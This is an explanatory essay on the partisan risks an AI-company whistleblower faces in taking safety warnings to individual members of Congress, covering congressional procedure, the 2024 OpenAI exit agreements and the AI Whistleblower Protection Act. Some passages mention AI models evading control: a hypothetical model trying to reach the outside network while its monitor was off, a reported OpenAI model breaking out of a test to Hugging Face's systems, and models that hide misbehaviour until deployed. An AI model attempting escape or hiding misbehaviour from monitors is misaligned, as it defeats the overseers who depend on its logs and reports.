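# Partisan risk in taking AI safety warnings to individual members of Congress

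## What happens to an AI safety warning handed to a member of Congress?

An AI safety warning is a claim by an insider, usually a current or former employee of an AI company, that an AI system or the company's handling of it poses a serious danger to the public. In the United States, the insider can take it to a regulator, a prosecutor, a journalist or Congress. Congress does most of its investigating through committees. A chair from the majority party runs each committee, and a ranking member leads the minority members. Every senator and representative also has a personal office, which can, without a committee vote, write to a company, criticise it in public or draw attention to the firing of an employee who complained.

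A member of Congress has a party and, usually, a next election. Partisan risk is the chance that the party's interest changes what happens to the warning. It can affect selection (which parts of the material the office releases), timing (when it releases them), framing (how it presents them) and belief (who accepts the claim once it is associated with a party). The legislator controls selection, timing and framing, but belief depends on the audience, so people of the other party may not believe what the office publishes, however scrupulous it is.

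A hypothetical case shows where these risks arise. An engineer at an AI company tests a model on long tasks that it carries out by itself on company computers. A monitoring program is supposed to record any attempt by the model to reach the outside network, and a person is supposed to read the alerts. The engineer discovers that the monitor was off for eleven days and that nobody noticed. The model tried to reach the outside network in 3 of the 200 runs that the monitor did record. Her file contains the logs, a message in which a manager calls the gap acceptable, and a later memo showing that the company repaired part of the fault. She contacts a member of Congress, and the warning passes through five steps: receipt, checking, a choice of what to use, release and follow-up.

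### Receipt

The member and the staff decide whether to take the engineer's call, and almost nothing constrains their choice. *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working With Congress*, from the House's Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, warns sources that offices have no obligation to work with them and have "far more work than bandwidth". The Ombuds is a nonpartisan body that advises House offices and does not accept disclosures itself. Congressional staff and advocacy groups told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that whistleblowers typically approach oversight committees, their own representatives or senators, or the committees that write the laws in the relevant field. Some work with several offices at once, according to GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2019).

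The Ombuds advises a source to bring a short summary and a timeline to the first meeting and to leave the documents behind. The engineer can instead list the records that Congress might request from the company. The Ombuds explains why in a companion guide for House staff, *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers*: an employer may call copying documents theft, and a private company may bring a costly defamation suit that wrecks a career even if it fails. Under many whistleblower laws, the right to speak to Congress overrides a non-disclosure agreement, but not every employee is covered by such a law.

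The Ombuds recommends that she also agree on ground rules with the office at the outset, covering how far it will keep her name out of the matter and what it may do with her evidence. These rules depend on the office's good faith, and the Ombuds mentions no penalty for abandoning them.

### Checking

After a whistleblower gets legal advice and hands over the file, the member's staff decide how closely to examine it. The Ombuds suggests follow-up questions and, where possible, ways to confirm the story without exposing the source. No law requires an office to act on a disclosure, even one that alleges a crime.

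The technical safety claim, the part of a warning that can be tested against evidence, is hard for a congressional office to judge. A dated settings file would settle the engineer's claim that the monitor was off for eleven days, but her claim about the model's behaviour is a matter of probability. Suppose the company repeats the test 50 times and finds nothing. If the true rate is 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent, and the runs are independent, the chance of 50 clean runs is 0.985 to the power of 50, about 47 per cent. The company's answer would be honest, but it would be very weak evidence against her claim. It would take about 200 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one attempt.

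The result also depends on the test conditions. The model may behave differently with other instructions, fewer tools or a safeguard switched on, so the engineer and the company can report different rates without either of them lying. The company holds the evidence, including the model, the logs and the settings. Because of the monitoring gap, even the company may have no record of what the model did during those eleven days.

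Another, smaller problem is that a Senate aide weighing the engineer's claim may never have used the kind of system it concerns at work. The Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, has cleared three AI chat tools for staff but none of the more advanced "agentic" tools, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, as NPR reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). (The House has separate rules, which let staff use tools from several AI companies for specified purposes.) An aide can call an outside expert, but the expert won't have the company's logs either.

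### Choosing what to use

The member decides which parts of the file to use. Any duty the member has under law or chamber rules to keep a secret depends on whether the secret is the engineer's name or her documents.

House rules give a whistleblower's name some protection. Clause 21 of the House Code of Official Conduct, which the Ombuds reprints in *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021), forbids members and staff from "knowingly and willfully" making public the identity of anyone who reported wrongdoing under a federal law that gives a right to make protected disclosures to Congress. The ban does not apply if the person consents in writing or has already gone public, or if a committee chair discloses the name after two-thirds of the committee vote that doing so serves the public interest. The House adopted the rule after members of both chambers threatened to name the source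 of a 2019 complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *New Rule Prohibits House Members from Disclosing Identity of Whistleblowers*.

The rule binds only the House, so an engineer who would rather go to a senator should ask what rule, if any, the senator's office follows. It also covers only people who report under a federal whistleblower law, and there may not be one that applies to a complaint from an employee of a private AI company.

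The engineer's documents have much less protection than her identity. Clause 21 leaves members free to publish the substance of a disclosure so long as it does not identify the source. She may owe her employer a duty to guard trade secrets, but the Ombuds tells House staff that there is "no restriction" on Congress's ability to receive, possess and use them. As a matter of good practice, the office should consult her and get her consent before acting on what she has shared. Publishing the substance can also expose her. The Ombuds reminds offices that information known to only a few people can identify its source, and only a handful may have known about the engineer's eleven days.

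The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), introduced in May 2025 and now before the U.S. Senate, would protect the engineer who gives a warning but change almost nothing for the member who receives it. It would forbid employers to punish a worker for lawfully reporting an AI danger to certain recipients, including "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". It would cover a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that she had found one. If the company fired her, she could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive those rights.

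S. 1792 imposes duties only on the employer. It does not require the member to check the claim, publish the whole file or keep it private. If a legislator released the manager's damaging message and held back the memo about the repair, neither the engineer nor the company could bring a complaint against the legislator under the bill. The bill might still affect House members indirectly. As a federal law protecting disclosures to Congress, it would probably bring AI employees within clause 21, which would oblige House members to keep those employees' names confidential.

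### Release

The member also decides when and how to release the material. Neither clause 21 nor S. 1792 sets a release date, so an office can publish as soon as it has checked the claim, or hold the material for a hearing, a vote or the last weeks of a campaign.

A member's own legal exposure depends on how they use the warning. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause says members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either house. It shields them from lawsuits and prosecution over legislative acts, and from having to explain those acts to a grand jury. The Supreme Court set the limits of this protection in two cases about senators who publicised material.

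On the night of 29 June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska convened a subcommittee he chaired, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, and put all 47 volumes into the public record. The press later reported that he had arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to print them. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, nobody could make Gravel answer for what happened at the subcommittee meeting, and that an aide who helped him shared the immunity. The clause did not protect the arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was "in no way essential to the deliberations of the Senate". The Court added that the clause does not permit a senator or an aide to break a valid criminal law while preparing a legislative act.

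In the second case, Senator William Proxmire gave his monthly "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful public spending in 1975 to the agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson, a scientist who studied jaw-clenching in monkeys as a measure of aggression. Hutchinson protested before publication that the press release's summary of his research was inaccurate and incomplete, but the senator's aide thought it fair. Proxmire's office sent the release to 275 people in the news media and later sent a newsletter to about 100,000 readers. Hutchinson sued for defamation, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that a speech in the Senate would be "wholly immune" but that the press release and the newsletters were not.

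Protection therefore depends on the forum, regardless of whether the material is accurate. A senator who reads the engineer's log on the Senate floor, or questions an executive about it at a committee hearing, has full protection even if the extract misleads. A senator who puts the same extract in a press release has to rely on the ordinary defences to a defamation claim. Briefing a reporter is more like the Beacon Press arrangement than like debate, and probably falls outside the clause too. The Ombuds advises House offices that want to release sensitive material to do so in a way the clause covers.

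Even where the Speech or Debate Clause doesn't apply, defamation law does little to stop a senator from releasing documents selectively. It punishes damaging falsehoods, so a company would have little to sue over if the senator released genuine documents but left out one awkward memo. A famous AI company would probably also count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the senator knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Court didn't require Hutchinson to prove this because he was an obscure researcher before Proxmire made him known. An individual employee named in a release might not have to prove it either.

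The Speech or Debate Clause does not protect the engineer. The privilege belongs to the senator, and an aide can claim it only on the senator's behalf. In *Gravel*, the Court allowed a grand jury to ask the aide where the classified documents had come from, as long as the questions did not concern a legislative act.

### Follow-up

Once the warning is public, the office decides whether to pursue it further. A member acting alone can write to the company and to any agency that has tested the model, give more speeches, brief reporters, and question witnesses at hearings of his or her own committees. In House committees, each member has up to five minutes with each witness. The company can leave the member's letters unanswered.

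Forcing it to produce the logs requires a subpoena, a legally binding order for documents or testimony. Committees issue subpoenas and can authorise them by majority vote. Most House committees also let the chair issue one alone, often after consulting or notifying the ranking member, while most Senate committees let the chair issue one with the ranking member's agreement. A member who is not a chair cannot call an official hearing, although the minority on a committee has a limited right to choose witnesses. Any committee member, including one in the minority, can move for a subpoena, as Rapallo (2026), a former Democratic staff director, points out in *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority*. Representative Summer Lee, a Democrat, won a vote to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein despite the chair's opposition.

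In 2017, the Justice Department and a senior senator disagreed over how much weight one member's request carries. In *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017), the department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that only each house, its committees and their chairs have constitutional authority to investigate the executive branch. Other members, including ranking members, could ask for information, and the executive could answer "at its discretion". Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, called this "nonsense" in a letter to the president, a fellow Republican, which his committee published as *Grassley Calls on President to Rescind OLC Opinion Shielding Bureaucrats from Scrutiny* (2017). He argued that the Constitution does not mention committees and that every member needs information to legislate. He added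 that Congress obtains the "vast majority" of its information voluntarily, even when a chair asks for it.

Grassley came out ahead in the exchange. The White House (2017) told him in July that the opinion did not state administration policy and promised its best efforts to answer individual members of either party, though committee requests would come first. Rapallo adds that Grassley held up the nomination of the office's next head until he obtained similar commitments. But neither side claimed that one member could force an answer. The dispute also concerned government agencies, and a private AI company owes an individual legislator no comparable courtesy. Grassley's point about voluntary disclosure still helps the engineer, because a company may choose to answer a letter rather than see it in the newspapers.

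The engineer may hear nothing more. GAO recommended that offices write down what follow-up whistleblowers can expect and tell them (Federal Times, *How Congress can better protect whistleblowers from retaliation*, 2019). Offices can ignore the recommendation.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and will take over the committees' powers in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats and outside groups have signalled oversight of AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, joked on election day about the need to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas. Until January, a Democratic office that wants the engineer's logs has to persuade a Republican chair or win over Republican votes. After that, a Republican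 office will have the same difficulty with Democrats. An employee who thinks only a subpoena will bring out the evidence will then have a practical reason to choose one party's office over the other's.

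## What can a member of Congress do for an AI whistleblower?

The case for taking a warning to one senator or representative rests on two claims. The first is that the member can publicize the warning, which forces the company to answer it in public. The second is that the member can protect the whistleblower, because a company will hesitate to punish an employee while someone in Congress is watching. But publicity does not guarantee protection, and the engineer who reported the eleven-day monitoring gap could still lose her job even if a senator got the story on the evening news.

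### Fire alarms and police patrols

Congress cannot watch everything it oversees. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for trouble in government agencies without waiting for complaints, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it relies on outsiders to report trouble and then responds. Patrols take staff time even where nothing is wrong, so a Congress that waits for alarms may be saving staff time rather than neglecting its job. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* includes interest groups, constituents and whistleblowers among these outsiders in its account of the theory.

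The theory concerns agencies, whose budgets and powers Congress controls. Congress has much less hold over a private AI company, which may be able to ignore an alarm at less risk than an agency can. But Congress is also less able to patrol an AI company. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observed that the United States had mostly not required safety tests before release or outside audits. They add that often only the people who built a model can recognise its risks.

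Companies may also create many AI dangers without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that learns from its own safety test that its new model can, with some manipulation, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. They write that a prosecutor might find a charge to bring after a disaster, but that the illegality of the company's conduct is "highly uncertain". An agency warned beforehand might have no rule to enforce.

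In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) apply the same reasoning to a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

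A member of Congress can act on a warning even when no law has been broken. For example, a senator can ask a company why it switched off a monitor that no statute required, and can propose a statute requiring one. This is the best reason for an AI employee to consider going to Congress.

The theory is less useful for predicting whether a particular member will respond. Hall and Miler (2008) wrote that political scientists knew "far less" about individual legislators' decisions to intervene than about the procedures that let outsiders raise an alarm. Each member has some reason to leave oversight to others, since all of Congress benefits when it is done well but one office has to do the work. But a member can earn public credit by answering an alarm, especially one that embarrasses an opponent, so partisan risk begins when members choose which alarms to answer.

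### Why one office, and why the minority?

A member's personal office can write to a company as soon as the member decides to, while a committee investigation needs a willing chair and time on the committee's calendar. An employee who fears that a company will release a dangerous model next month may care more about speed than about a committee's subpoena power.

Members of the minority party matter because the majority may prefer to avoid a subject, particularly if its own party runs the agency that should have acted. In 2024, Democrats held the White House and the Senate, and a Democratic president had appointed the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Senator Grassley, a Republican, first publicised the OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC. He was then the ranking member of the Budget Committee, which has no obvious connection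 to AI disputes.

### The OpenAI agreements of 2024

The dispute began with the contracts that OpenAI gave to departing staff. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that these contracts barred former employees from ever criticising the company. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed (passage quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

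OpenAI backed down within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

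On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They called on AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, support open criticism and not punish people who went public after other processes had failed. They also asked for an anonymous channel to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, but did not mention Congress.

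The same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. A letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, set out four alleged faults, which Warren and Trahan (2024) quote:

- The ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
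- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up the payments that federal law offers to whistleblowers.

The complaint was about contracts, although many of the employees' worries were about dangerous models. The SEC could act on the complaint because it has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it.

The letter reached the press through Grassley. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, published on 13 July, states that the newspaper obtained the letter from his office. His office also gave a copy to Reuters, which published *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). The whistleblowers had given his office the letter, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure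 agreements with employees*. They could therefore reach a national audience while remaining anonymous.

On 22 July, Senator Brian Schatz, three other Democrats and an independent wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about safety testing, security and the employment agreements. They cited newspaper and magazine reports as background (Schatz, 2024), including a 12 July Post article on employees' complaints that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date.

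Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI on 19 and 29 July, and he wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked it for permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. The second question was a good test of the complaint, because employees who asked for permission presumably believed they needed it.

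In his letter, Grassley cited the rushed GPT-4o tests as a reason to let employees speak, but he asked only about contracts and disclosures, not about safety testing. The letter helped employees who wanted to complain much more than it helped anyone trying to find out whether the tests had been adequate.

When members of Congress amplify a warning, they can also make one source look like several. Grassley cited the Post's story of 13 July to support his concerns, although the Post had got the whistleblowers' letter from his office. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, cited Grassley's letter as a sign of growing bipartisan concern. The concern may well have been sincere, but these documents are not separate confirmations of the whistleblowers' allegations.

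### What did the members change?

OpenAI made its largest concession before any of these members wrote to it. Six days after the Vox report, and two months before the first of the senators' letters, it promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for this concession. The company's anonymous hotline for employees predates even the Vox report. OpenAI told the five senators that it had opened the line in March 2024, while OpenAI (2026) gives the date as April.

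The members obtained a written account of OpenAI's practices. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered the five senators on 31 July, nine days after they wrote and about two weeks before their deadline. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he promised that OpenAI would not enforce its bans on criticism, except where the company and the employee had agreed not to criticise each other. He also repeated a pledge to devote 20 per cent of the company's computing resources to safety research over several years. His assurances mostly covered things the company had already announced or done, but they were now in a signed letter that others could check.

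Warren and Trahan learned about the hotline from Kwon's letter and quickly followed up. On 8 August they asked how many reports it had received, how many had reached OpenAI's board and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook, which allowed reports to government, conflicted with an employment agreement. The general answer that one office had obtained allowed another to ask more precise questions. Republicans controlled the House at the time, so Trahan was another minority member without control of a committee.

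The cause of the changes OpenAI made in July is less clear. The company told the senators that it had sent employees a further notice that month and updated its documents. The SEC complaint also became public that month, Grassley's staff called twice, and the five senators wrote to the company. Any of these could have prompted the notice, or OpenAI may have been finishing what it had begun in May.

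In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, says in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI was the first leading AI company to do so. Pressure from legislators may have contributed, but so may the months of bad press. The policy also left out much of what had worried the open letter's signatories. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) defined an AI safety concern as a violation of law, regulation or company policy, which excluded dangers that broke no rule. OpenAI broadened the definition in a January 2026 revision, which gives unsafe model outputs as an example. By then California had passed its own AI whistleblower law and AIWI had sent OpenAI a detailed critique, though OpenAI said its revision was already under way.

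The affair also put an insider's account on the official record. On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the open letter, testified at a Senate hearing. Saunders (2024) described the company's Superalignment team, whose job was to find ways of handling AI systems that might "hide misbehavior until deployed". He told the senators that the team no longer existed and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. A hearing let an insider contradict the company under his own name, which an exchange of letters between a senator and Altman did not. But the hearing came eight weeks after the five senators wrote, and a single member could not have held it without a committee.

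Congress's most lasting contribution may be legislation. Journalists forced OpenAI to change its exit agreements, but only Congress can make such agreements unenforceable at every AI company in the country. Bullock and Arnold write that the controversy over the agreements helped convince lawmakers that AI employees needed new protection, and Grassley later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

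### Can publicity prevent retaliation?

A member of Congress cannot order a company to reinstate an employee or pay her lost wages. If S. 1792 became law, a fired employee would take her case to the Department of Labor and could eventually have a jury trial, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Without such a law, someone fired for reporting a danger that breaks no law is "doubtful" to have any legal recourse, in Bullock and Arnold's view. The member can offer publicity and perhaps an introduction to a lawyer or an advocacy group.

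The threat of publicity can deter retaliation by making it more expensive. Suppose firing the engineer is worth $5 million to her company, but a public scandal over it would cost $20 million. If managers expect a 10 per cent chance of a scandal, the expected cost is $2 million, and a company that cared only about money would fire her. If a senator's promise to publicise any reprisal raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected cost is $10 million and the firing no longer pays. The senator may also raise the cost of a scandal, since a company that hopes to influence AI legislation has reason to avoid a fight with someone who votes on it.

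This reasoning has several weaknesses in practice:

- The company has to know that the senator is watching over this particular employee. An anonymous source may have to give up her anonymity, which was itself a form of protection.
- Managers can punish people without firing them, for instance by moving them off important projects or passing them over for promotion. A senator will struggle to make news out of a disappointing performance review.
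- Congress may lose interest before the company does. A firm that dares not dismiss someone during a week of headlines can wait a year.
- The company can give another reason for the dismissal, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is true.

OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a firing is retaliation. She had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. OpenAI attributed her departure to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said it was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, say almost nobody could prove that the firing was retaliation. A legislator who took up such a case would have to rely on one side's account or obtain personnel records that the company has no duty to hand over.

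The OpenAI case of 2024 does not show that a legislator's attention protects whistleblowers. Altman said that the company had never used its right to cancel vested equity, so there was no known cancellation for Congress to reverse. Press coverage made Kokotajlo's equity safe in May. If the SEC whistleblowers escaped punishment, their anonymity may be the reason.

AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure is a share of cases, so it does not show that going to Congress is safer. Suppose 950 whistleblowers complain inside their companies and 50 go outside. If companies punish 10 per cent of each group, internal reporters will account for 95 of the 100 retaliation cases, even though both groups faced the same risk.

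Testing whether going to Congress protects whistleblowers would require comparing similar employees who did and did not approach a legislator, and even that comparison could mislead in either direction. Some people go to Congress because their employer has already fired them, which would make contact with a legislator look dangerous. Others get a senator's attention because they are well known and have good lawyers, and their employers might have left them alone anyway, which would make contact look protective. The claim that Congress protects whistleblowers is plausible, but it is not well enough established for an employee to risk her job on it.

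### Is attention enough?

A member of Congress can draw attention to a whistleblower's concerns without resolving them. When Grassley wrote on 1 August 2024, OpenAI had not given his staff the employment records they had been requesting since July, his spokesperson said in The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Two years later, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for the logs of several cybersecurity incidents. The company replied within three weeks but withheld the logs. Casar (2026) called its response "insufficient", though he thought it revealed significant security errors.

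Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, called congressional oversight "badly needed" but said the five senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the fear of speaking out, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Employees may not believe a company's promise to welcome criticism. Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another AI company could offer its employees much the same contract.

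Defenders of going to Congress can reply that the alternatives may produce neither attention nor resolution. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the whistleblowers' complaint by mid-July 2024, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation, and the agency did not answer the newspaper's questions. An internal report may go no further than the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company. If the engineer's employer has already called the monitoring gap acceptable, a senator's public letter could be an improvement even if the company never releases any logs.

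The reply is weaker when the alternative is going to a newspaper. Journalists got more out of OpenAI in six days than the members of Congress demonstrably did that summer. But Bullock and Arnold point out that S. 1792 would not protect an employee who took her warning to the press. If the bill passes, she could get much of the publicity of a news story, with far better legal protection, by giving her file to a legislator instead. However, the legislator, rather than the employee, would then decide what the reporter sees.

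## Do both parties protect whistleblowers?

Democrats and Republicans have voted together for whistleblower laws for decades, but both parties' record of supporting individual whistleblowers is mixed and has depended heavily on whom the whistleblower accused. Besides legal protection, an employee of an AI company needs a legislator who will back her even if her claims hurt the legislator's own party. A vote for a whistleblower law doesn't show that a legislator will do this.

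A self-interested legislator could easily support a whistleblower law and then abandon a whistleblower. Suppose a senator values a disclosure that embarrasses the other party at 5 points and one that embarrasses his own party at −3. When he votes on the law, he doesn't know whom future whistleblowers will accuse. If either party is equally likely, he expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1 point per disclosure, so he votes for it. If someone then accuses his own party's president, he loses 3 points and has a reason to discredit a person protected by the law he supported.

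### Votes for the rule

The longest record concerns federal employees. In 1988 Congress passed a bill to protect those who reported wrongdoing, but President Reagan let it die by not signing it after Congress adjourned. Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored a new version the next year. The Senate passed it 97 to 0, the House agreed without a recorded vote, and President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed it as the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The act uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard that S. 1792 would extend to AI workers.

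Courts later narrowed the act, for example by denying protection to employees who were not the first to report a problem. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 reversed several of these decisions. Senator Daniel Akaka, a Hawaii Democrat, sponsored it, and Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley were among its Republican cosponsors. Darrell Issa, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, introduced a House version with Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat. Both chambers passed the Senate bill by unanimous consent, which means that no member objected and there was no recorded vote. President Obama signed it that November.

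Unanimous consent is weaker evidence of support than a vote of 97 to 0, because a member who dislikes a bill may stay silent. It also lets a single opponent hold up a bill. In December 2010, after both chambers had passed versions of an earlier enhancement bill, one senator anonymously blocked it in the last days of the session, and its supporters had to start again in the next Congress.

Grassley and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, co-chair the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus and still work together on the details of the law. *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, describes their effort to ease the burden of proof for federal employees whose job is to investigate misconduct. Most federal whistleblowers need to prove only that their disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the agency's action against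 them. Courts and the board that hears federal employment disputes have required investigators to prove "actual retaliation", which is harder. In October 2025 the two senators asked the Supreme Court to apply the easier test to everyone, and Wyden then cosponsored Grassley's 2026 bill to write it into law.

The dispute matters to AI safety staff because many of them also find faults as part of their job. The engineer who discovered the monitoring gap was testing a model at the time. A law that treated her report as routine work could fail to protect the people most likely to notice a danger.

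### The progress of S. 1792

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act began with equal numbers of Republican and Democratic backers. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, took up the companion bill in the House, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons. Coons said he had long worried that technology companies knew much more than regulators and the public about the harms of their products. Grassley said whistleblowers help Congress keep pace with the industry.

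The bill then stalled. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, chairs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support. A year after its introduction, the bill had six cosponsors, one more than at the start, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no action beyond the referral.

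The proposal's supporters looked for ways around the committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment improves on S. 1792 by covering contractors, although according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), S. 1792 itself covers independent contractors. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, contains separate whistleblower protections.

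In late September, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent before Congress left to campaign. The attempt failed, and The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. It is not established who objected, or why. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. S. 1792 may have been one of them. But KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* reports that senators of both parties were blocking fast-track requests in the last week before the recess. Objections on the floor are public, but a senator can stay anonymous by objecting earlier, when party leaders check with offices.

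Even if the objector were identified as a Republican, that would not show that the party opposed the bill. One senator might dislike a clause, want the committee to examine the text first, or be retaliating for an objection to his own bill. The failure shows only that Grassley could not get all 100 senators to let it through.

It is also unclear whether the final defence bill will include the whistleblower amendment. At the start of December, Congress had not finished the bill, and the AI provisions attracting most attention concerned chip exports. If the amendment is left out, S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then run the Senate committee that has held the bill since May 2025, so the next attempt may depend more on Coons than on Grassley.

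### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The best-known test of support for an individual whistleblower began on 25 July 2019, when President Trump called Volodymyr Zelensky, the new president of Ukraine. A CIA officer learned from colleagues that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a leading candidate for the Democratic nomination, and Biden's son Hunter. The officer first had a colleague raise the matter with the CIA's top lawyer. The officer was uneasy about how the agency was handling it and then approached an aide on the House Intelligence Committee, chaired by the Democrat Adam Schiff.

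The aide advised the officer to find a lawyer and complain to the inspector general of the intelligence community, an internal watchdog. The aide also told Schiff some of what the officer had said, without naming the officer. The New York Times reported this contact on 2 October, after the complaint had become public.

The officer filed the complaint on 12 August. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general and a Trump appointee, judged it credible and an "urgent concern", which the director of national intelligence must by law send to Congress. Atkinson saw some signs that the officer favoured a rival candidate, but wrote that they did not change his conclusion. The acting director, Joseph Maguire, withheld the complaint after consulting the Justice Department, which said it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson told the intelligence committees in September that a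 complaint existed.

Both parties initially supported the officer's right to reach Congress. On 24 September the Republican-controlled Senate agreed without objection to a resolution calling for the complaint to go to the intelligence committees. The House adopted a similar resolution the next day by 421 votes to 0. Members could vote for these resolutions to support the rule without taking any view of the officer or the accusation.

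#### How did the early contact become an argument against the complaint?

On 17 September, before the contact was public, Schiff said on MSNBC, "We have not spoken directly with the whistleblower." He may have meant only himself, but viewers would naturally have taken "we" to include his committee's staff. The Washington Post's fact-checker judged the statement false and gave it the newspaper's worst rating. Schiff later said he should have been clearer, and that he had been thinking of whether the committee had heard from the officer since the complaint was filed.

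Trump claimed that Schiff had "helped write" the complaint. Schiff's office denied that the committee had seen it in advance, and no evidence has emerged that anyone there drafted it. Republicans on the committee asked to question the officer, partly about the contact with Schiff's staff. Schiff refused, saying the testimony would be redundant and would endanger the officer.

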